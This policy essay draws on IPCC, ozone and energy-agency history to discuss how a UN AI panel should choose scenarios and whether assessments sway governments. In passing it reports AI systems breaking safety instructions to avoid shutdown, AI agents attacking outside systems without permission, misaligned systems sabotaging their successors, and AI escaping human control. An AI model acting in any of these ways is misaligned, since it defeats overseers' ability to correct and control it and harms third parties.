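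Modellers can reply that governments asked how to meet a strict goal after decades of rising emissions, and that the models showed what this would take. *Scenarios* adds that some of the models' limitations are not inherent. In 2018, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues replaced much of the carbon removal with changes in diet and lifestyle, faster electrification and deeper cuts in other gases, although nearly all their pathways still needed some removal. One of the four pathways shown in the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C that year did not use bioenergy with carbon capture and storage.

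Fuss's count is a measurement, but the claim that the pathways weakened governments' efforts is the critics' judgement. So is their warning, also reported in *Scenarios*, that a lack of transparency about the models could undermine trust in the IPCC. The chapter describes these debates as lively but mostly academic, so any loss of trust was probably greatest among specialists.

An AI assessment could rely on future safety research in the same way. Assessors could avoid this by showing the same response twice, once with the research succeeding and once with it failing.

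### What governments removed in Berlin

When governments reviewed the IPCC's mitigation summary line by line in April 2014, they removed figures that grouped countries by income. The figures showed how quickly emissions had grown in upper-middle-income countries, including China. Governments were about to negotiate the Paris Agreement, and some feared that the grouping would be used to justify new obligations.

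Governments also cut most of the summary's section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had co-led the underlying chapter, wrote in an open letter that almost 75% of the text was removed. By his account, governments would approve the section only if nothing in it made any of them uncomfortable. He suggested calling the result a summary *by* policymakers rather than *for* them. The deleted material stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

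Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, who also helped write the report, were more sympathetic to the governments. They pointed out that any way of grouping countries has political consequences and grouping them by income is one of several defensible choices. Anyone can confirm the deletions by comparing the draft with the final text, but the explanations for them come from participants' accounts.

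The governments fought mainly over who was responsible for emissions and what countries owed one another, rather than over how bad climate change might get. For AI, this suggests a sentence such as "the United States and China cap the size of training runs" would meet more resistance than a frightening projection of AI capabilities. Governments don't approve the text of the UN panel's report, so they can't delete such a sentence, but they can still ignore the report, refuse to fund the panel or decline to share information with it.

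### The 2007 sea-level range

The IPCC's 2007 report projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. The range left out the possibility that glaciers and ice sheets would rapidly speed up their flow into the sea. The omission was defensible because the available models couldn't reproduce the speed-up that satellites had recently shown in Greenland and Antarctica.

The report disclosed the exclusion and stated that if the extra ice flow grew in line with warming, the upper end would rise by another 10 to 20 cm, to as much as 79 cm, and that larger values were possible. But the table listed 59 cm, and many people quoted that as the worst case. Scientists were finding new reasons to worry at the time, yet a reader who compared 59 cm with the previous report's upper figure of 88 cm could conclude that the danger had shrunk.

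| IPCC report | Projected rise by the end of the century | Treatment of ice flow |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9 to 88 cm | Omits uncertainty about ice flow in West Antarctica |
| 2007 | 18 to 59 cm | Omits rapid changes |
| 2013 | 26 to 82 cm | Includes rapid changes, but not the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet |
| 2021 | 28 to 101 cm | Includes them, and adds that nearly 2 m can't be ruled out |

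The four ranges cover slightly different periods and use different methods, so the changes between them don't come from ice flow alone.

Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues used the case in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) to argue that panels seeking agreement tend to leave out extreme possibilities that policymakers need to know about. Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the group responsible for the report, replied with several colleagues who had helped write it that the report had stated clearly what it couldn't quantify. Both descriptions are fair. The report disclosed the exclusion, but the claim that readers widely misunderstood it is based on commentators' impressions, not a survey.

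An AI projection can have the same gap. Extending historical doubling times to 2030 leaves out most of what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. The IPCC's 2021 solution would work here too. It kept the extreme case for sea-level rise out of the main range but gave a figure for it in metres in the same summary, labelled "low confidence".

### Two extreme AI cases

Some researchers fear an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence for one. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

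Their model assumes that AI systems do all AI research, so better software means more or better researchers. The growth rate of software quality, A, is then proportional to A^(λ−β), where λ measures how much progress extra research labour brings and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, continues at the same rate if r equals 1, and slows if r is below 1.

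With central values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, r is about 1.4 and each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, software quality doubles nine times in about 17 months, a roughly 500-fold improvement, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start. If λ were 0.81 instead, r would be 0.8, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last, and software quality would double only three times in the same 17 months, an improvement of about eightfold. Chan and colleagues estimate r separately for three areas of AI research, and two of the three uncertainty ranges extend below 0.8, so the data are consistent with either outcome.

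Loss of control is the other extreme case, and an intelligence explosion could make it more likely. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord warns that automated research may speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond. Chan and colleagues add that misaligned systems could sabotage their successors if people no longer check the work closely.

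The United Nations panel already mentions both cases, but unevenly. It carefully attributes the expectation of a feedback loop in AI research to "some forecasters", but its list of possible trajectories puts self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology" under "long-term" without giving a date, condition or likelihood. A minister can't tell whether the panel expects this or merely considers it possible.

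#### What the September paper asks for

Chan and colleagues address their recommendations to policymakers. They want companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, and governments to run war games and prepare emergency plans for "a variety of scenarios involving extreme AI progress". They also suggest international agreements and research on how to verify them. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which summarises the paper, names heads of government among those who need to prepare.

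The paper contains no request for the UN panel, the OECD or the International AI Safety Report to examine these cases. An assessor can cite it as evidence that prominent researchers take an intelligence explosion seriously, but not as a request to include one in a scenario. There is still a practical argument for including one, since many governments couldn't write an emergency plan for extreme AI progress without outside help. Cass-Beggs and da Mota came closer to the question of scenarios. Their workshop's main finding was that governments must prepare for the full range, including superintelligence within five years.

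#### Reasons to leave them out

Sceptics have several reasons for leaving these cases out or calling them speculative. Field (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, notes that many researchers reject the idea of an intelligence explosion and that the field has a record of failed promises. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some observers also think that AI's present role in research is fairly mundane, comparable to programmers moving from machine code to modern languages or accountants moving from paper to spreadsheets.

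Chan and colleagues themselves give technical reasons for doubt. Training runs can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. Experiments also need computing power, and if that need grows in proportion to model size, the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an explosion. Economists have tested this kind of growth model against growth of a few per cent a year, but here it would have to describe much faster growth. Taken to its limit, it predicts infinite progress in finite time, which is impossible.

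Chan and colleagues warn that a country may threaten or attack first if it expects a rival to gain a decisive lead. Publishing an official scenario that makes such a lead look imminent could increase that risk.

Most of these reasons justify adding a label but only weakly support omission. In the sea-level case, the models were also poor and the science was disputed, yet leaving the process out of the range still misled people. The case for omission is stronger when a panel knows so little that it could only repeat other people's speculation. This may become a serious problem for AI. In Field's study, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to keep more of the systems that are best at coding and research internal, out of public view.

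A single label for a "loss of control" scenario would be misleading because the evidence is much better for some parts than for others. Assessors could label each part separately.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible label |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems break safety instructions to avoid shutdown | Laboratory tests | Observed in tests |
| AI agents attack outside systems without permission | The July attack on Hugging Face | Observed in use by a developer |
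| Full automation makes AI research accelerate | Central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, from limited data | Possible, disputed |
| AI systems permanently escape human control | Arguments about more capable systems | Speculative, with severe consequences |

### Whether to attach probabilities

A reader can't tell from a label such as "possible" whether to expect something once in ten cases or once in a thousand. Climate researchers argued about this problem after the IPCC's 2001 report projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100. The range rested partly on scenarios from the IPCC's 2000 Special Report on Emissions Scenarios, which deliberately did not rank them by likelihood.

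Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that policymakers have to weigh how bad an outcome is against how likely it is. If the experts won't estimate the likelihood, he argued, people who know less will do it for them. He preferred probabilities openly based on judgement to none at all.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that attaching probabilities borrowed from the natural sciences would make the scenarios look more certain than they were. Emissions depend on human choices, which nobody can repeat under controlled conditions to see how often each result occurs.

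Schneider was right that readers will supply their own numbers. Someone who treats the OECD's four trajectories as equally likely gives accelerating progress a 25% chance. If the OECD had listed artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as separate trajectories instead of as variants of one, the same reader would give accelerating progress a 40% chance, without any new evidence about AI.

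Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection applies mainly to political choices, so an AI assessment could treat technical questions differently. Experts could estimate the chance that r is above 1 once AI does all AI research, without estimating the chance that governments will agree on a cap.

Pouget and colleagues warn that political interests are especially likely to dilute findings when an assessment assigns likelihoods to future scenarios. Even without governments involved, the UN panel's members could compromise on a figure that none of them believes. If half of them put the chance of an intelligence explosion by 2030 at 2% and the other half at 30%, the average would be 16%. Publishing both groups' estimates and reasons would be more honest and would fit the panel's mandate, which covers scientific disagreement as well as consensus.

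### Who selects the scenarios

Few people have the right expertise, and they tend to know one another. According to *Scenarios*, the climate modellers who took over the IPCC's scenario work became a small, close-knit community that met almost every other month for several years. Most of their models came from Europe, the United States and Japan. Two of the three founders of the consortium that coordinated the work had also written the 2000 scenarios.

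The September paper shares six of its 22 authors, including Bengio and Hinton, with the 2026 International AI Safety Report. If the next Safety Report cites the paper as evidence for an intelligence explosion, some of the report's authors will be citing their own work. This would give a sceptical government a reason to ask for reviewers from outside the group, even though the overlap doesn't make the evidence worse.

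An assessment's credibility depends on the criteria for selecting scenarios as well as the people involved. The Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios partly for plausibility and partly to be thought-provoking and diverse. This is a sensible way to prepare a workshop, but an official assessment that did the same would have to tell readers that the inclusion of an extreme scenario is little evidence of how likely it is.

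#### Company ties

In the September paper, four authors list OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft among their affiliations. People inside the companies are hard to replace because they can see systems and data that outsiders can't. Their interests could bias them in either direction. Predicting enormous power for their products may attract investors, but the paper also recommends audits and limits that would burden their employers.

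The UN panel has such ties too. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) mentions that Jian Wang, one of the two Chinese members, founded Alibaba Cloud. It also lists the panel's donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation. These ties don't show that anyone altered a finding.

#### Regional balance

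The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each, and eight members come from African countries. The US and China together have a tenth of the members but, according to the panel, 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

This balance probably helps the panel's legitimacy, but it may also affect which futures the panel examines. Pouget and colleagues predicted that countries that fear missing out on AI would resent a report about advanced risks, while countries such as the UK and US would worry that a broader report would dilute the focus on those risks. The prediction came from a 2024 workshop, and nobody has measured whether it came true.

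#### Governments' objections and published reactions

In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, and its representative called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. She objected to the panel's role before it had published any scenarios. Leaving restraint or loss of control out of the scenarios would therefore probably not have won American support, though it might matter more to governments that accept the panel but dislike particular policies.

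Reactions to the July report show how much readers choose for themselves what to emphasise. Fudan University praises the report for treating AI neither simply as a threat nor with uncritical optimism, and for putting the Global South at the centre of governance. The university mentions loss of control only in a list of problems with AI agents. By contrast, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) opens with the finding that nobody can guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm, and covers the benefits later.

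Two articles can't show whether the report gained or lost trust. The panel states near the front that its members agree broadly and need not endorse every point, but Shein's article doesn't mention this. This suggests that if the panel wants readers to know that an extreme case is disputed, it should say so in the same sentence as the claim, because journalists will quote that sentence.

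## Whether scenario choices change what governments do

A government can trust an assessment and still do what it had already planned. For a scenario to change policy, someone in a ministry has to receive it, read it, use it in preparing a decision, and decide differently because of it.

Most governments that receive a scenario probably won't change a decision because of it. Suppose the UN panel sends one to all 193 member states. If half of the governments read it, a quarter of those use it in a decision, and a fifth of those decide differently as a result, it will have changed decisions in about five governments. That could be enough if the five include the United States or China. The number of governments that received the report is the easiest figure to collect, but it is almost useless for judging the report's influence.

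### Why a citation is weak evidence

*The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) describes several ways policymakers use research. They may use it to solve a problem or to support a position they already hold. Research may also gradually change how they see an issue without affecting any identifiable decision. A citation in a speech or a law is equally consistent with either of the first two uses.

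An assessment can also influence governments without being cited. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, the Saudi technology minister said that two countries held 90% of the world's computing power for AI. The UN panel gives the same figure for the largest AI supercomputers, but he doesn't credit the panel in the automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He may have taken the number from the panel's report or from somewhere else.

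To show that an assessment influenced a government, a researcher needs some evidence of what the government would otherwise have done, such as an earlier draft of the law or the minutes of a meeting where officials changed their minds. Famous cases also make assessments look more influential than they usually are. *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), edited by Ronald Mitchell and colleagues, examines why some assessments have a large effect and many have hardly any. The three cases below are among the best known, so they can show how influence works but not how often it happens.

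### Chlorine and the 1990 ozone treaty

The ozone case comes closest to a response scenario, because assessors compared the same atmosphere under different control schedules. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which carry chlorine into the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so they would keep accumulating even if emissions were halved. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that stabilising their concentrations would require a cut of roughly 85%. This implies that the amount natural processes removed each year was only about 15% of annual emissions at the time, so a 50% cut would leave emissions more than three times as high as removals.

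Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) describes how assessors compared future chlorine levels under different schedules for cutting emissions. The 1989 international scientific assessment put chlorine at about 3 parts per billion and found that it would at least double over the next century even if every country obeyed the Montreal Protocol. For the Antarctic ozone hole to heal, chlorine had to fall to about 2 parts per billion, which required ending emissions of CFCs and of several chemicals that the treaty didn't yet cover. Governments agreed to do so in London in June 1990.

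| Chemical | 1987 treaty | 1990 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs | Halve by the end of the 1990s | End by 2000 |
| Halons, used in fire extinguishers | Freeze | End by 2000, with exceptions for essential uses |
| Carbon tetrachloride | No limit | End by 2000 |
| Methyl chloroform | No limit | End by 2005 |

The decision closely matched the analysis, but other factors could also explain it. In March 1988, scientists reported ozone losses over the northern mid-latitudes, where most rich countries are, and the chemical company DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In May 1989, several months before the assessment was complete, about 80 countries declared in Helsinki that they wanted to end CFC use by 2000. Parson also gives a large role to panels of industry experts, who reported which substitutes would work and how soon.

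The Helsinki declaration makes it unlikely that the 1989 assessment caused the decision to end CFC use, although American officials had published similar chlorine calculations in 1988. The calculations probably mattered more for methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride. Few people outside the industry had heard of these solvents, and adding up chlorine from every source made their contribution clear.

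AI assessors have no equivalent of chlorine, as the earlier comparison with carbon dioxide showed. They could still copy the method of showing one outcome under several schedules, including the current rules.

### The 1.5°C report and net-zero targets

When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, they invited the IPCC to report on warming of 1.5°C. The panel published its report on 8 October 2018. In the report's pathways that keep warming to about 1.5°C, global carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 to 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

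One week after publication, British ministers asked the Committee on Climate Change, the government's independent adviser, whether the UK should tighten its target of cutting emissions by 80%. In May 2019 the committee recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made that target law in June. France and New Zealand passed net-zero laws later that year.

The process that led to the law began before the final report was published. In April 2018, six months earlier, the British government announced that it would ask for this advice. The committee also found that net zero would cost about as much as the 80% target had been expected to cost when Parliament adopted it in 2008, because clean technology had become cheaper. There were mass protests in central London in April 2019. Sweden had already passed a law in 2017 to reach net zero by 2045, so a country didn't need the report to set such a target.

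The report probably influenced the choice of year more than the decision to act. The Paris Agreement only called for balancing emissions and removals in the second half of the century, which could mean 2051 or 2099. The report's date of around 2050 gave ministers a year they could put in a bill. Setting a target does not guarantee that emissions will fall, however, and global emissions from fossil fuels were higher in 2024 than in 2018.

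### The energy agency's net-zero pathway

The IEA published *Net Zero by 2050*, a target-seeking scenario, in May 2021 at the request of the British presidency of that year's climate summit. Most of the attention went to its finding that the world would need no new oil and gas fields beyond those already approved if demand fell as fast as in the scenario.

The clearest example of a changed decision comes from a bank. In December 2022, HSBC said it would stop directly financing new oil and gas fields, citing the IEA's pathway. Its cut-off date for new fields, the end of 2021, closely follows the IEA's. But campaigners and shareholders had been pressing HSBC for years, and the bank could still lend to the companies that developed the fields.

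Courts have used such pathways more cautiously. In November 2024, a Dutch appeal court overturned an order that required Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030. The judges accepted that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but found that the available pathways for the oil and gas sector did not support a specific percentage for a single company.

The Saudi energy minister dismissed the pathway as a sequel to the film *La La Land*. Asking for a scenario evidently doesn't commit a government to following it. The British government had asked for the report, yet it held a new licensing round for North Sea oil and gas in 2022 and approved the large Rosebank field in 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices.

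The reaction also shows how easily readers turn a conditional finding into an instruction. The agency described what one pathway required, but both campaigners and oil ministers often read it as "stop drilling". An AI assessor who included a halt in a scenario should expect a similar misreading, however carefully the text is worded.

### Experiments with officials

Experiments can separate the effect of information from the effect of protests or prices. Valentina Bosetti and colleagues ran one with policymakers and negotiators at the Paris climate summit, reported in *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (2017). Participants estimated how much the world would warm by 2100, saw a summary of climate models' forecasts and then revised their estimates. They gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs. They revised their estimates more when they also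 saw the results of individual models, but the format made no difference to a comparison group of business students. Evidence from students may therefore be a poor guide to how officials will read an AI scenario.

In *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (2015), Shardul Phadnis and colleagues had transport experts judge possible investments before and after working with several scenarios. The experts' confidence did not change on average, but they came to favour an investment more if it had done well in a scenario and less if it had done badly. They also preferred flexible options. This supports the view that the choice of scenarios matters. If every scenario in a set makes a testing law look useless, officials will probably favour the law less.

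Other trials have tracked what governments actually did. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues invited randomly selected Brazilian mayors to a session on research showing that reminder letters, a cheap measure, make people more likely to pay their taxes. Attending the session made a mayor's municipality about 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) is less encouraging. It covers 73 trials in 30 American cities, and most of the trials tested small changes to letters and other messages. The cities later adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence made little difference. The main factor was whether the city already sent that kind of message. The adoption rate was 67% when it did and 12% when the message was new.

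A reminder letter is far simpler than AI policy, and a city can copy it within weeks. If the pattern holds for AI policy too, a response scenario is most likely to affect a ministry that already has a relevant bill or programme. For example, a scenario about incident reporting could change the details of a draft law but might have no effect in a country where nobody is working on one.

### What governments have done with AI assessments

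#### The Safety Report and the national scenarios

The International AI Safety Report has played at least an indirect part in legislation. An expert group appointed by California's governor cited the 2025 edition in its report on frontier AI policy, and the state's AI safety law of September 2025 drew on that group's recommendations. The Safety Report may have supplied arguments for the law, but the law's sponsor, Scott Wiener, had already put a stricter bill through the legislature in 2024, before the first full edition came out.

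There is less evidence that scenarios change what governments do. GO-Science writes that departments across the British government have used its earlier scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are in "regular demand". But GO-Science is describing its own work, and it names no decision that the scenarios changed. The health department's exercise, described earlier, shows that scenarios were used but not that they changed a policy. The best-documented use of the OECD's trajectories is by another assessment, the Safety Report.

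*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes two large government decisions and doesn't attribute either to an assessment. In June, an American executive order set up a voluntary system that gives the government up to 30 days' access to leading models before release, and ruled out mandatory licensing. The European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI by 16 months. Both decisions left developers with fewer obligations than safety advocates wanted, a few months after the Safety Report had warned of growing risks. The report may still have had an effect, since the rules might have been even weaker without it.

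#### The UN report in Geneva

The UN report reached governments more directly than any of the others. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres announced on 1 July that it was going to every government that morning, and added, "Do not wait." Five days later, the panel presented the report in Geneva. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the Dialogue.

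Several speakers mentioned the report. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, called it useful and thought it would help leaders make the right choices. Algeria's minister took note of it "with appreciation". Uruguay's representative, speaking for the G77 and China, a large group of developing countries, said it confirmed concerns they had already raised. Uruguay's praise is poor evidence of influence, because a government that finds its existing view confirmed has no reason to change its policy.

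Roberto Viola, speaking for the EU, praised the panel's preliminary findings. But he complained that governments were making decisions based "on projections, on advocacy, on competitive pressure" and called for peer-reviewed evidence instead, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). This criticism, from one of the panel's strongest supporters, matters to anyone hoping to persuade the panel to publish more scenarios.

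The Dialogue's results look much like what governments wanted beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement that the Dialogue's co-chairs later observed: AI's promise for development, the gaps in countries' capacity, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None of these concerns how fast AI will advance or whether anyone should slow it down.

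New proposals in Geneva are also hard to attribute to the report. Guterres called for an AI Child Safety Pledge, under which companies would test any system children can access. The report covers harm to children, but he said the pledge built on earlier work by the UN and its members.

There are signs of a subtler effect. Tanner and colleagues summarise anonymous remarks from a discussion among policy specialists on 23 July. Participants thought the panel's report had extended the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building into safety and security. They also saw different forums converging on the same risks, partly because of this report and the Safety Report. This is the gradual change of outlook that Weiss described, and it could matter more in the long run than a line in a communiqué. But these are the impressions of people who follow such reports professionally, collected within three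 weeks of the meeting.

The Dialogue also gave the report no decision to influence. The ozone assessment informed a treaty that governments were about to revise, and the British climate committee had a statutory target to advise on. In Geneva, most ministers had three minutes to speak, and the outcome was a summary by the co-chairs. The next session is on 3–4 May 2027 in New York, and the panel's next annual report will inform it, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Even a much better report in 2027 could have no visible effect unless governments bring something to decide.

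### Whether leaving responses out makes AI look inevitable

Supporters of response scenarios fear that officials who see only capability trajectories will conclude that they cannot change AI's course. The UN report is a partial test of this, because its executive summary describes rapid progress without working through any response in detail.

The speakers in Geneva didn't sound resigned, and several thought of responses to AI without needing a scenario that included them. Lesotho's deputy prime minister concluded from the report that AI's impact would depend on the policy choices governments make now. Eswatini's prime minister wanted enforceable rules and said AI systems shouldn't determine their own growth outside human authority. Richardson (2026) notes in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* that several leaders, including Ireland's president, warned about companies moving towards recursive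 self-improvement and argued that only the UN had the legitimacy to stop AI from crossing dangerous thresholds.

This is an imperfect test, though, because the panel's members told delegates from the stage that the future was open. Bengio said that "we still have agency", and the head of the working group on human rights and information described AI manipulation as engineered rather than inevitable. Governments that had given up on influencing AI might also have not attended, or not said so.

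The evidence better fits a weaker version of the claim, that officials have options but only vague ones. Participants in the July discussion found the Geneva talks abstract and high-level. A call to keep AI below dangerous thresholds doesn't specify where the thresholds are, who would measure them or what happens when a company crosses one. A response scenario would have to specify all three. However, short speeches and geopolitical rivalry could explain the vagueness just as well as the contents of the report.

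The rest of the evidence comes from other fields. Kim Witte and Mike Allen combined many studies of health campaigns in *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000). Frightening messages changed behaviour most when they also told people about something effective they could do. Without that, people tended to become defensive, for example by denying the danger. These were individuals deciding about their own health, whereas a ministry has staff whose job is to look for options. The finding makes the inevitability claim plausible for the public and perhaps for a busy minister, but nobody has shown it for governments reading an AI assessment.

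### Whether including responses makes governments reject an assessment

The opposite worry is that governments will reject an assessment that describes regulation or restraint. The United States is the obvious example, but it objected too early to be reacting to the UN report. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts that the United States spoke against the UN's plans in a Security Council debate in September 2025. That was months before the vote on the panel's membership, in which Newsday reported that only the United States and Paraguay voted no.

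Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said in New Delhi in February that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI and that the UN Dialogue has an "atmosphere of fear" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He also criticised policy that focuses on "speculative risks". Dropping every response scenario would not meet any of these objections. To satisfy him, a panel would have to say less about the risks themselves and perhaps operate outside the UN.

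The Safety Report supports the same conclusion. Its trajectories contain no response scenarios. The United States supported the previous edition, but IISD does not list it among the countries on the advisory panel for the 2026 edition. Leaving responses out of the scenarios was evidently not enough to keep American support, though the report does cover risk management elsewhere.

American opposition is only partial. A White House adviser sent to Geneva spoke about adoption and growth. The month before, a State Department official had opposed global standards but seen value in coordinating on "real-world harms," according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* (2026). A scenario in which countries share reports of cyberattacks by AI agents might provoke less resistance than one with an international licensing body. Governments' objections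 may depend on which response a scenario includes, as readers' objections did in the earlier experiment on scientists' advocacy.

A government that accepts the panel but dislikes restraint would be a better test. El Salvador co-chaired the Dialogue, and its vice president, Félix Ulloa, told the meeting that the challenge was not to slow technological progress. He might well object to a scenario in which governments cap the size of training runs. No major international AI assessment has yet published a developed restraint scenario, so it is unknown whether he would then dismiss the panel's findings on child safety or cybersecurity.

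In climate and energy, some governments have rejected assessments that others used or defended. In December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the 1.5°C report, which governments had requested. Six months later, Britain used that report to justify a new law. The IEA kept its net-zero scenario despite the American threat to leave, and other members defended it. An assessment that includes responses can evidently lose one government and remain useful to another, so the harm depends on which government leaves. For AI, losing the United States would be especially damaging, because American companies develop most of the leading models.

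The panel could test both claims before its 2027 report by randomly giving 300 officials from many countries one of three versions of a short chapter: capability trajectories alone, the same trajectories with a testing law, or the trajectories with the testing law and a halt. The officials would say how much they thought governments could change AI's course, which policies they would consider, and whether their ministry should endorse the chapter. With 100 officials in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points between two groups, so the experiment would detect only large effects. It would also measure what officials say rather than what their governments do, so the panel could also ask the officials' ministries for their draft positions before the May meeting and compare these with their final positions.
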